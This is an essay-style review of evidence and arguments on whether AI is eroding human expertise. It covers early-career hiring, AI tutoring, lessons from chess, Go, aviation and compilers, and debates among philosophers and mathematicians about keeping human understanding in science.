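The best-known evidence on entry-level jobs comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). According to Ide, they found a 16% relative decline in early-career employment in the American occupations most exposed to AI, but no corresponding decline for senior workers. This decline is relative to less exposed occupations, so if jobs for young people in those occupations had grown by 10%, the actual fall in the most exposed ones would be about 8%. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), whom Ide also cites, found that companies adopting generative AI cut junior employment by 9% compared with other companies, while senior employment was unaffected.

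Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, report that a 2026 version of the Brynjolfsson study still finds a substantial decline among workers aged 22 to 25, but they describe several reasons to doubt that AI is the main cause. Jobs exposed to AI tend to be ones people can do from home, and when Lambert and Schindler (2026) accounted for both AI exposure and remote work, the link between AI and junior hiring weakened. In Germany, Arntz and colleagues (2026) found no statistically significant link once they allowed for remote work and the recession, which they consider the main cause. Ando and colleagues (2026) found that job advertisements in exposed occupations fell across 110 economies after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for juniors than for seniors.

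Some of these findings could be true together. Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant relative increase in unemployment among recent American graduates, but a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop counts as employed. It is also hard to blame AI for a decline that began in late 2022, when AI could do far less of a junior programmer's job than it can now, though it may well have contributed more since then. The cause matters less for passing on expertise, because if remote work makes companies reluctant to train juniors, the field still ends up with fewer trained people.

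In a survey experiment in mid-2026, Rost and Stephany asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity. Some managers read that the work was standardised, and others that it required judgement and knowledge of the context. The second group was less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. The managers also expected AI to reduce their hiring of both beginners and experienced people over the next two years, with a larger reduction for beginners.

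These are answers to a questionnaire, and firms may act differently. But if firms do what the managers say, they will still want beginners who can exercise judgement, while AI does the simple work through which beginners used to acquire it. This may already be happening at software companies. Rost and Stephany cite Westby and colleagues (2026), who found that junior software vacancies fell relative to senior ones after ChatGPT was released, and that employers asked for more experience in the remaining junior jobs.

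One possible result is a small elite of experts. Modern Descartes' *Expertise in the Age of AI* (2026), an essay on hiring junior engineers, guesses that people need about five years' experience to add much to what coding agents do, and that perhaps half of new computer science graduates will never reach that level. Top companies compete for the few who might reach it in two or three years. These numbers are one person's guess. If progress depends mainly on the best experts, though, a field could get by with far fewer beginners, provided companies can tell early which ones will become experts.

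Students seem to be reacting too. Computer and information science was until recently one of the fastest-growing fields in the United States, but undergraduate enrolment fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026), citing data from the National Student Clearinghouse. Over two years, enrolment fell by 18% in undergraduate programmes and 27% in graduate programmes.

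The figures don't show why students left. Some may have chosen computing for the salaries and would never have become experts. Still, companies may not notice the effects until about 2035, when someone who chose another subject in 2026 would have had five years' experience in computing.

### Could AI train people faster than apprenticeship did?

The length of an apprenticeship is a poor guide to how long it takes to learn a job. In Garicano and Rayo's model, the senior stretches out the training to get more work from the junior. In the simplified version above, the most profitable length of training is ten years, however quickly the junior could learn. An AI tutor doesn't benefit from the junior's labour, so it could teach the job much faster.

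Although AI made trainees unprofitable to employ, it could also lower the cost of teaching them. In the example of the trainee programmer, the company spent $40,000 a year on senior staff time. If an AI tutor did most of the teaching and that cost fell to $5,000, the company's yearly loss would shrink from $50,000 to $15,000. The trainee could cover that loss by accepting a salary of $45,000 instead of $60,000, which many people would do for a good career.

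The most striking evidence for faster training comes from a computer tutor that predates today's AI. DARPA, the American defence research agency, built it to teach navy sailors to run information systems. *DARPA Digital Tutor* (Fletcher and Morrison, 2012) reports that after 16 weeks the tutor's graduates were better at troubleshooting than sailors with an average of about nine years' experience. The groups were small, and the designers had based the tutor closely on the methods of expert human tutors. It also taught sailors to find faults that have a definite answer, which is easier to practise on a computer than choosing a research question.

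Evidence on current AI is more limited. In the trial that Riva and colleagues describe, physics students learned more from an AI tutor than from a good class, but they were learning a set topic, not a profession. In another randomised experiment, a system called Tutor CoPilot suggested questions and explanations to human tutors as they taught. According to The Slow Panic's *the apprenticeship cliff*, their students became more likely to master the topic, and students whose tutors had lower prior ratings improved the most. If that holds in workplaces, it could reduce the problem in Ide's model, because a novice with a mediocre mentor would lose less.

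AI may be best at teaching the skills people will need least. *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) found in a small survey that the skills people thought AI was most useful for teaching were also the ones it could most easily automate. The survey measured perceptions, so this evidence is only suggestive. A plausible reason for the overlap is that when a computer can check answers, the same checks can be used to mark students' work and to train an AI to do the task. Students could therefore get plenty of practice at skills that nobody will pay them to use.

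Judgement is harder to practise through simulation. With an AI playing the confused customer, a programmer could work through hundreds of real failures from old projects in a few months, more than a junior used to see in five years. But a chemist can't learn to recognise a contaminated sample without handling samples. Old failures also have known causes, while an experienced engineer also has to decide which small anomalies in current work are worth a week's investigation. To find out whether simulation teaches that, someone would have to follow people trained this way into real jobs and compare them, years later, with people who learned as juniors.

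## What happened to human skill where machines took over earlier?

Chess players, Go players, airline pilots and programmers have seen machines take over work they were good at, some of them decades ago. None of these cases closely matches AI that does research, but they cover much longer periods than any experiment with today's AI.

### Chess with a program's help

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The next year Kasparov tried a form of chess in which both players could consult a program during the game. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalls beating the grandmaster Veselin Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess, then only drawing 3–3 a month later when both had programs. The programs had cancelled out Kasparov's advantage in calculation.

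For some years, a person and a program together could beat a program alone. In a 2005 tournament open to any combination of people and computers, a strong player with a fairly weak laptop outplayed Hydra, a chess supercomputer. The winners were two American amateurs running three computers at once. They knew less about chess than the grandmasters they beat, but Kasparov thinks they were better at directing their computers.

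The advantage of human-computer teams over programs alone may have been narrower than this story suggests. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances by such teams between 2005 and 2008 with 849 by programs alone, using a later program to evaluate the moves. Teams took 42 of the top 50 places when ranked by how often they chose the move that the later program rated best. They did slightly worse than the programs when ranked by the average size of their mistakes, although some of those programs had more time to calculate.

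The advantage then disappeared in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the official rules allow programs. Jon Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes what a person could still add in 2017. Edwards prepared a move that programs had overlooked because it seemed to lose a piece, and its strength became clear only a few moves later. Five years later Edwards won the world title with two wins and 14 draws, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. In another game of that final, Edwards had a plan too long for the programs to foresee, but it needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a player to claim a draw after 50.

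In the world final that ended in 2016, 87% of the games were draws, according to The Washington Times (2016). The share was about the same in the final Edwards won, but *32nd ICCF WC statistics* shows that one player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games. Excluding that player's games, 97% were draws. The next final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and ten wins. All ten wins resulted from one player's sudden death, according to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025). The ten players who received those wins drew all their other games and shared the title.

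Edwards expects other professions to go the same way. Chess shows that a period in which people improve a machine's work can end, in this case within about twenty years. But a draw between two teams doesn't prove that the people contribute nothing. A direct test would have teams play against the same programs running alone. Chess also has a ceiling, since nobody can improve on perfect play, which may well lead to a draw. People might find something to add for longer in research, which has no obvious ceiling of this kind.

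### Human players after the machines won

Chess players without computer help are now far weaker than the best programs. *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* puts Stockfish's rating above 3,600, compared with 2,839 for the best human in August 2025. If the two ratings are comparable, the standard formula predicts that the human would score about one point in 80 games.

People kept playing chess after machines surpassed them, and they improved. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) analysed 11.6 million moves from games involving the top players of 1985 to 2021. The quality of play mostly rose steadily, and the best juniors improved sharply in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet arrived. The record for the youngest grandmaster has fallen from 15 years in 1958 to 12 years and 4 months. Kasparov points out that a child no longer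 needs a professional trainer to get a top-level opponent.

Bilalić and colleagues also found that the best players' accuracy rose with the strength of the best available program. This is weak evidence that stronger programs caused the improvement, since any two things that rise over the same 36 years will look related. The neural-network programs that appeared in the late 2010s had no clear effect on the best players.

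Go gives better evidence, because superhuman programs arrived suddenly. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and the public could use similar programs from 2017. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. For each position, the superhuman program KataGo estimated the chance of winning after its own best move and after the professional's move. The move's quality score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance and the professional's gives 52%, the professional's move scores 97.

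The scores hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016–17. Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game, and they got much better at doing so. Before AlphaGo, the first move that made a game different from all earlier games scored about 0.6 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. After AlphaGo, it scored only about 0.1 points lower.

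Memorising the programs' moves probably explains only part of Go players' improvement. Brinkmann and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, cite evidence that human moves matched a program's choices much more often from 2017, which suggests some copying. But Shin and colleagues found that quality also rose among the 60% or so of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It also rose after move 20, when players can't rely on memory because 99% of games have reached a sequence nobody has played before.

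Comparing moves before and after AlphaGo can't rule out other causes of improvement, but Bilalić and colleagues describe another study by Shin's group that compared players with and without access to the new programs. Professionals serving in the Korean army, who had no access, didn't improve significantly, while their peers did. This is good evidence that people can learn from a machine far better than they are, and against the idea that such machines inevitably cause never-skilling, where people fail to develop a skill in the first place.

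Go also counts against the claim that a field must stall without human practitioners. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself, without human games, and reached a rating of 5,185. No human has exceeded 3,900, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025). Knowledge of how to play Go therefore advanced without Go experts, though it still required experts in machine learning. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the program could measure its own progress in a way that a chemist can't.

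The rules of competition help explain why human skill survived. Professionals who study with a program still have to play without it, so they benefit from what they learn. In correspondence chess, where players can use a program throughout the game, human skill no longer determines who wins. Most mathematicians and programmers work under conditions closer to correspondence chess, because they are allowed to use AI on the job.

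People like watching other people compete, which also pays for professional chess skill, even though nobody needs it to find good moves. The New Atlantis describes the chess world watching Magnus Carlsen win the human championship in London while stronger programs played one another online.

### Pilots who must take over

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process may increase the problems with its human operators instead of eliminating them. Designers automate the routine work and leave people responsible for abnormal conditions. But operators learn how the process behaves by controlling it every day, so automation takes away the practice they need for emergencies. Operators get less practice as systems become more reliable, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on training.

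Bainbridge also noticed that the people supervising automated plants had often run them by hand earlier in their careers. Their successors would not have that experience.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested which skills pilots lose by putting 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and switching off different parts of the automation. The pilots had an average of nearly 18,000 hours of flying. All 16 had trained extensively in flying by hand, but only two said they ever practised with neither the autopilot nor the display that shows a pilot how to steer.

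The pilots' physical skills held up well. When they flew the arrival by hand from basic instruments, they went off course in one of 48 assignments and strayed from their altitude in five. With the autopilot on, they never went off course and strayed from their altitude in one assignment.

The pilots had more trouble keeping track of the flight. None of them ever practised navigating without the flight computer, and when they had to do it, four didn't set the correct final course and seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing. Three descended below the minimum safe altitude. Only one pilot made no significant navigation error.

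The researchers then introduced faulty instruments and secretly disabled the usual warnings. Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but when one altimeter failed, five of the 16 never checked the others, and all five left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 pilots slowed down until the stall warning went off. Pilots who had practised handling puzzling readings in regular training did no better, perhaps because that training covered only a few familiar failures.

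Researchers had found the same split in 1971, when pilots who had not flown for four months kept their hand-eye skills but got worse at recalling procedures. The later study had not tested its pilots earlier and had no comparison group, so it couldn't measure how much skill they had lost. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the flight made more navigation errors, perhaps because they had stopped following what the automation was doing and so lost practice, or perhaps because they were less attentive people. All of the pilots in the experiment had once mastered manual flying, and Casner and colleagues warn that the result may not hold if airlines cut that training.

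Accidents don't clearly distinguish between these explanations. NASA slides on cockpit automation list atrophied skills as one cause of accidents, but they classify the 2013 crash of Asiana Flight 214 in San Francisco under a lack of monitoring or understanding, because the crew lost awareness of what was happening. As with the Polish colonoscopy doctors, a person can have a skill and still fail to use it in time. Flying also became much safer during the decades when airlines automated it, so some loss of manual skill may have been an acceptable tradeoff.

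The findings are more worrying for technical work than a general decline in flying skill would be, because working out where you are in a long procedure and which instrument to distrust is much like debugging, which also suffered most in the trial with the Trio programming library. The problem extends beyond aviation. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on keeping skills, notes that soldiers must stay ready for some tasks they may never perform for real.

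### Compilers and machine code

Programmers often compare AI to the compiler, which took over a skill nearly all of them once needed. Early programmers wrote machine code, the instructions a processor carries out directly, or assembly language, which gives those instructions short names. To add two numbers, they had to specify where to fetch each one and where to store the result. In 1957 IBM released a compiler for Fortran, a language in which a programmer could write C = A + B. Many programmers doubted that the compiler could produce code as fast as theirs, but compilers improved, and most programmers today have never written a useful program in assembly language.

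A few specialists kept the skill. Engineers who design processors and compilers need it, and others write small parts of operating systems, video software and cryptographic code by hand when they need extra speed or exact control over timing. Software advanced enormously in the meantime, which shows that a field can advance even when most of its practitioners lose a basic skill.

Critics of the comparison reply that a compiler is predictable. A programming language's rules fix what each line means, and a compiler with the same settings normally turns the same program into the same instructions. An AI agent works from a request in ordinary language, which leaves much more undecided. If someone asks for a program that deletes inactive accounts, the agent may have to decide whether a customer who pays every month but never logs in counts as inactive. A programmer using a compiler has to decide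 that in the code.

The people who built compilers understood how they worked. When a compiler produces a wrong instruction, an engineer can usually find the faulty rule and correct it. Developers train a language model instead of writing its rules, so they often can't trace a mistake to a particular cause.

Neither difference is absolute. Compilers have bugs, and their optimizations sometimes surprise experienced programmers. AI also writes ordinary source code, which people can read and test much more easily than machine code. An agent that had to prove its program met a precise specification would be more like a compiler, though writing the specification is a large part of the skill that programmers kept when they stopped writing machine code.

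### Who has to step in, and who pays for practice?

| Case | Must a person still step in? | Who has the old skill? | Who pays for practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | No | Many professionals and amateurs | Audiences, sponsors and the players |
| Airliners | Yes, sometimes within seconds | Pilots, though some parts fade | Airlines, partly because regulators require it |
| Compilers | Rarely, and usually with time to find an expert | A small number of specialists | Companies that build processors and compilers or need very fast code |

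A skill can become rare without much harm if people seldom need it in a hurry. When a compiler fails, a company can wait a week for one of the few people who can fix it, and the fix reaches everyone who uses that compiler. A pilot with a false airspeed reading can't wait, so every crew needs the skill to handle one. Much AI-written software is closer to the compiler case, but a hospital system or a power grid may need someone on the spot who already understands it.

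A few specialists are enough only if their knowledge applies widely. An expert in machine code can work on thousands of programs because they all use the same instructions. If Naur was right that outsiders struggle to understand a particular program, a company whose agents wrote its software would need to keep some of its own people in practice, as each airline does with its pilots.

The largest difference from these earlier cases is who has a reason to pay for maintaining human skill. Regulators require pilots who fly on instruments to have recent practice, but they don't generally require programmers or chemists to show every six months that they can work without AI. Few people would pay to watch them do it, either. A company that needs a person to step in once every few years has to pay for practice that looks wasted the rest of the time, while a competitor that skips it will have lower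 costs until something goes wrong.

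## If AI did all research better, would human understanding still matter?

Paying people to stay in practice makes sense if they may have to step in when a machine fails. But AI might one day do every research task better than people, including finding and fixing its own mistakes, and human experts would then be poor substitutes even in an emergency. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) gives the fullest argument that people should keep doing science anyway.

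Heidari and Mohseni, a computer scientist and a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, begin with an imaginary oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains its answers. It might supply a vaccine against a new virus, or a proof that a computer can check. They think people should use the answers. But nobody could explain why the vaccine works, or continue the research if the oracle disappeared.

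They assume that AI does the main work of science more accurately, more efficiently and with less bias than people do, but not that it pursues human aims. More capable models therefore can't disprove their argument, though such models could easily disprove the claim that AI explains proofs badly or misreads odd measurements.

### What people would have to keep

Heidari and Mohseni hold that one indispensable aim of science is "durable collective human understanding", which they define as a community's shared grasp of how and why the world works. Members show this grasp by explaining, predicting and contesting claims. No single member has to know everything, but the members together must, and they have to pass these abilities on to newcomers. Human ends and values determine which understanding is worth pursuing.

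A doctor may know from clinical trials that lithium works but not know why. An archive of such facts wouldn't meet the aim, however accurate it was, and neither would a brilliant generation that trained no successors. Besides following explanations, people must be able to challenge and reject claims, and to keep working without depending on any one AI system. The personal AI textbook that Gowers imagined would meet this standard only if its readers also learned to challenge its claims.

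Heidari and Mohseni give three reasons for caring about human understanding. First, it is an achievement with value of its own, beyond the knowledge it yields. Second, it is useful, because people who understand a system can anticipate, diagnose and correct its failures. Third, self-determination depends on it. A society governs itself only if its people can decide together what to pursue, and they can't contest or correct what they don't understand.

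They derive a two-part test from these reasons. A research community may delegate a task to AI only if it can still independently understand, defend and contest the resulting claims, and will keep the skills to do so. Accountable people must also be the ones who judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

The test permits a lot of delegation. In a review of a well-organised literature, AI can find and screen the papers, because the understanding comes mainly from putting them together. But in ethnography, the researcher's relationship with the people they study is the method, so replacing the researcher with AI changes the research. AI can check a proof that people wrote and understand. If AI also wrote the proof, a successful check verifies the result, but people still don't understand it.

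Heidari and Mohseni want papers to state whether any human can explain an AI-found result, and whether an argument relies on results that nobody can explain. Suppose AI verifies 10,000 findings a year in some field and people work through 500. After ten years, 95,000 findings would remain to be studied. People would have to choose among them, and Heidari and Mohseni would start with those whose failure would do serious harm, those that many other findings depend on, and those that bear on what people should pursue.

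Heidari discloses that Claude suggested the wording of both the definition and the test in their paper, and that she adopted it with minor changes. Claude also identified four of the main objections. This is consistent with the test if Heidari and her co-author can defend every claim, but it means people can meet the standard while AI does much of the thinking.

### Objections and replies

Insisting on human-led research could lead to deaths if AI working alone would cure a disease years sooner. Heidari and Mohseni reply that doctors can use a treatment before anyone understands it, as they did with general anaesthesia for more than a century. A drug that AI discovers could go to patients once it had passed trials, while researchers worked out its mechanism. They add that when people use things nobody understands, they lose the ability to correct the consequences. In an extreme case, humanity's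 survival could depend on being able to rebuild or replace the systems it relies on.

This reply removes much of the problem but not all of it. Suppose a research programme would find a cure in ten years if it spent its whole budget on the search, but it spends a fifth on explaining earlier results. If progress depends only on spending, the cure takes twelve and a half years. If the disease kills 10,000 people a year, 25,000 people die during the delay. Heidari and Mohseni concede that money spent on understanding existing results isn't available for finding new ones, but they think their three reasons justify the expense.

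They also allow an exception for urgent needs. Researchers could leave investigation and interpretation entirely to AI if the stakes were exceptional, a democratic process approved the arrangement, the researchers disclosed it, and the results got priority for later study. People would still choose the questions. Deciding what counts as exceptional would be difficult. Cancer kills millions of people every year, so a government that took the exception seriously might apply it to much of medicine.

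Another objection is that everyone already relies on experts they can't check. A patient trusts a cardiologist, and the cardiologist trusts the chemists who made the drug. Heidari and Mohseni answer that in these cases somebody in the community understands the science, and others can question that person and hold them responsible. If only an AI understands a result, the community has no such person. But people could question the AI, and if its answers taught them enough to argue back, the community would have people who understand the result. The dispute is therefore about AI that people rely on without learning from it.

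Heidari and Mohseni don't rule out AI systems becoming members of the scientific community, although current systems stake no reputation on their claims and a profession can't sanction them as it can its members. But they argue that an AI's understanding wouldn't help people govern their world unless people came to share it. This argument rests on the view that science exists to serve human ends, so it won't convince anyone who thinks science aims at understanding, whoever or whatever has it.

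Heidari and Mohseni imagine an AI that knows human values perfectly and could choose research questions better than scientists and funders do. They compare it to an AI that could predict an election with certainty. Announcing the predicted winner wouldn't replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from citizens deliberating and voting. They think people likewise form their values partly by arguing about them. They admit that the public has little say over research today, and they would welcome AI that proposed agendas. Communities could also delegate many routine choices, as legislatures do.

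Science often loses understanding. For example, few physicists can derive all the results their instruments rely on. But Heidari and Mohseni argue that when scientists stopped doing a task in the past, the understanding usually passed to other people, such as toolmakers or specialists. AI can take over a task without leaving anyone who understands it, and can also take over the checks that would have let people notice mistakes.

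Their example is the four-colour theorem, according to which four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to a finite list of cases, and a computer checked more of them than any person could. Mathematicians debated whether this proved the theorem or only showed that it was true. They came to accept the proof partly because people had designed its strategy and could understand both it and the checking program. Heidari and Mohseni point out that an AI-generated proof may have no strategy that any human understands. The Riemann proof is in between, since Alpöge supplied part of its strategy but nobody has written up the whole argument for human readers.

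### If people could verify that AI was on their side

Heidari and Mohseni say that if researchers aligned AI with human aims and could verify that they had succeeded, human understanding would matter less as a safeguard against failure. Its intrinsic value and its role in self-determination would still matter as much as before.

| Objection | Part of the reply that survives | Part that weakens |
|---|---|---|
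| Human-led research costs lives | People can use a treatment before they understand it | People must be able to correct or replace failing systems |
| People already depend on experts | No human would understand the result | Little, since accountability depends on institutions |
| AI could join the scientific community | Its understanding would not be human understanding | People must check AI's work |
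| AI could know human values | Communities form their values by deliberating | Human choice is an independent check on AI |
| Science always loses understanding | AI may leave nobody who understands | People would miss errors if AI also did the checking |

Even a well-meaning AI could make ordinary mistakes, but people will be of little help in catching them if AI is as good as Heidari and Mohseni assume. Suppose AI gets one finding in 10,000 wrong, and human reviewers catch a tenth of those errors but wrongly dispute 1% of the correct findings. Out of 100,000 findings, the reviewers would catch one error and raise about 1,000 false alarms. People would be more useful against an AI that deceives them or makes the same mistake everywhere, though verified alignment would mostly remove the danger of deception.

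Self-determination would still matter, but it may not require many experts. A patient can decide whether to have an operation without being a surgeon, as long as someone honest explains the risks. If people could verify that an AI was honest, including about what it left out, they could presumably decide about a new technology in the same way. Aligned AI therefore weakens the case for human experts more than the case for human control of research.

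In a field like pure mathematics, few public decisions depend on the details, so the case for human understanding would rest mostly on its intrinsic value. That may be enough, because such a field is cheap to fund. Braverman puts the whole American academic research community in mathematics at roughly 8,000 people. If each cost $200,000 a year, the total would be $1.6 billion, or less than $5 per American.

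Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, also thinks a society that leaves most cognitive work to machines needs mathematically trained people throughout industry and government as "defense in depth" against blindly deferring to automated outputs. This argument mainly supports widespread mathematical education. It would be somewhat weaker if people could verify that the outputs are trustworthy, but nobody can do that yet.

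### The Fields medallists and their critics

Mathematicians had to argue about the value of understanding before AI had overtaken them at everything. On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, 25 Fields medallists issued a declaration. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, published the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. More than 7,200 people signed it within five days.

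The medallists argue that AI companies treat famous problems as benchmarks, while for mathematicians solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. After someone solved a famous problem, other mathematicians discussed and simplified the ideas behind the solution, often for years, until a student could learn them from a textbook. Some of these ideas eventually became tools that everybody uses. The medallists fear that machines producing true-or-false answers ever faster could "destroy fertile ground" for new ideas.

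They also worry about the "human transmission chain", in which mathematicians choose problems for students partly to develop their skills, and explain new ideas to one another in talks and private discussions. The medallists write that unless people are willing to take on AI's ideas and develop them, those ideas will never be fully alive, and the chain between mathematicians will break. The chain could indeed break if nobody learns the ideas. But if AI taught them to students well, human understanding could continue even with a machine as one link in the chain. Litt expects something close to this, arguing that people can understand mathematics more deeply even as its production depends on them less.

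In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that mathematics is in crisis and that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by looking at the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6 each time. He found that the same process always ends in a constant for higher powers. This didn't prove the theorem, but when he later learned about these sequences at school, he understood them much better because he had found them himself.

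Gowers refused to sign mainly because he doesn't think conceptual understanding is every mathematician's main goal. Some want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, for others it's the reverse, and many are somewhere in between. He thinks this variety has been good for mathematics and doesn't want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament is wrong.

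Someone who mainly wants to know whether a conjecture is true has less reason to object when a machine settles it, though they may still miss the pleasure of the search. Gowers has twice watched a model solve, in a single attempt, a problem he liked and had thought hard about. He found it "not particularly pleasant", though he was quite pleased to see the problems solved. But he hesitates to defend human mathematics on the grounds that people enjoy it, since that would mean resisting an easier method because a tiny fraction of the population enjoys a much slower one.

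Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, predicts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Nguyen accepts that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as mathematical understanding keeps changing. Mathematicians moved from geometric constructions to symbolic calculation, then to numerical algorithms and computer-assisted proofs. The classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Mathematicians already use theorems they haven't digested, so Nguyen sees building on machine-checked AI proofs as an extension of that practice.

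Nguyen is right that nobody understands everything and that people choose what to understand. But in each of these earlier cases, some human understood each part, or at least the method. Nguyen also compares famous problems to finding longitude at sea, once a great scientific challenge and now something anyone can do with a satellite receiver. Users need no expertise, but engineers understand the satellites. The example therefore supports letting most people forget a skill, which Heidari and Mohseni accept, but offers little evidence about what happens if everyone forgets it.

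Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but criticises them for blaming the companies. In the same Proofs and Prompts article, Doğan points out that universities spent decades rewarding mathematicians for publishing results, so it would be strange to blame machines for being good at it. Doğan also questions the assumption that AI will become extremely good at proofs while staying weak at the rest of mathematics. Sanderson (2026) asks what should replace proofs as the proxy and suggests that mathematicians give credit for new and compelling "motivated explanations".

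### Who should choose the problems?

If mathematics could be finished, people would eventually have no problems left to choose. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, thinks that people who expect this misunderstand what mathematics is. Even if AI had settled every problem in the Langlands program, a large set of conjectures linking number theory to other areas, Calegari thinks it would be naive to call number theory solved, just as it would be naive to say the periodic table solved chemistry.

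*A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh, 2026) contrasts two models of progress. In the "checklist" model, mathematicians work through a list of major problems. In the other, mathematics is never finished and depends partly on human purposes. The second model implies that there are always more choices to make, but that alone doesn't show that people should make them.

Braverman argues that most theorems have no direct practical use, so they matter only because people value them. Critics accuse mathematicians of moving the goalposts when they stop prizing proofs that AI can produce, but he regards moving them as part of the job. If someone invented alchemy and the price of gold collapsed, nobody would accuse the appraisers of cheating. He writes that "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*", though AI can help people explore and assess questions.

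This argument is persuasive about values but doesn't yet explain why the people choosing should be experts. Braverman adds that a community can judge credibly only if plenty of its members are actively doing mathematics. That may be too strong, since a good food critic doesn't have to be a good cook. But anyone can taste a meal, while following a theorem well enough to find it beautiful takes years of training, so mathematics would need people who could at least read it at an expert level, even if they never proved anything new.

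Gowers expects AI to eventually become better than people at posing problems, building theories and forming definitions, though he doesn't know when. Whether that undermines Braverman's view depends on what makes one question better than another. A question may be better because its answer would lead to 40 further results, and AI could well become the best judge of that. It may also be better because people care more about it, and while AI might predict that accurately too, it would still be predicting something about people.

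People could keep the final say and still rarely overrule AI. Heidari and Mohseni ask that people set the standards, endorse AI's proposals for reasons they can state, and keep real authority to reject them. If the proposals were almost always better by those standards, rejecting one would usually be a mistake. People who had only studied questions AI proposed might also come to like the kinds of questions it tended to propose. Its predictions of human taste would then be accurate partly because it had shaped that taste.

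### Does AI narrow what scientists study?

Some evidence suggests that AI may already affect which topics scientists study. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared papers that used AI with papers that didn't, across six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They mapped each paper to a point in a mathematical space, with papers on similar subjects close together, and measured how wide a region a batch of papers covered. The region was 4.63% smaller for the typical batch of AI papers, which is the figure Bisht and colleagues cite. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to engage with one another, so more researchers may have been repeating work without knowing it.

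The most likely explanation Hao and colleagues found was that scientists used AI disproportionately on topics that already had plenty of data. Questions about the origins of natural phenomena often have little data, so they may be neglected. But most of the AI in the study was older and more specialised than today's language models, and Hao and colleagues can't fully establish that AI caused the difference. Only 310,957 of the 41.3 million papers they studied, or 0.75%, were AI papers. Science as a whole would have narrowed only if AI drew scientists away from other topics, and comparing the two groups of papers can't show whether it did.

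*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked at whole disciplines instead, using the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. For each year, the researchers measured the average difference in vocabulary between pairs of papers. In physics and mathematics it hardly changed. In computer science, papers grew steadily more alike, but this began long before ChatGPT, as the field converged on subjects such as deep learning. Papers in the health and life sciences seemed to converge much faster after 2022, but most of that convergence disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases about things like licensing and authors' contributions.

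These results don't contradict Hao and colleagues, because a small difference among papers that use AI would barely change a whole discipline's average. AI could instead broaden some scientists' work. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) suggests that language models may help scientists enter new areas by guiding them through unfamiliar literature, code and methods.

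The clearest sign of narrowing comes from AI that proposes the research itself. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, had five agent systems, running on five language models, generate 219,655 research ideas. The ideas resembled each other more than human papers in the same areas did, and stayed much closer to the literature the agents started from than later human work did. They were also less like the research that people went on to do. An AI with better judgement than people could produce that last result by proposing things they hadn't thought of, but this explanation is unlikely because the agents' ideas also fell in areas where past research had less impact.

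Heidari and Mohseni treat such findings as a reason for caution about current tools, but think more capable systems might avoid the problem by deliberately varying their assumptions and methods. They would need to, because even good advice can do harm if everyone follows it. Suppose ten laboratories each choose their own approach to a problem, with independent 30% chances of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 97%. If all ten instead follow the same AI's recommendation, and that approach has a 60% chance of working, they succeed or fail together, and the field's chance falls to 60%. An AI advising the whole field could prevent this by recommending different approaches, but not if it gave each laboratory the approach most likely to work.

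## What are technical fields doing to keep expertise alive?

Human expertise will last only if people have reasons to become experts and someone notices when they haven't. In the second half of 2026, conference organisers and university departments began changing their rules partly for this reason, although some mainly wanted to cope with a flood of papers. Most of the changes are too recent to have shown results.

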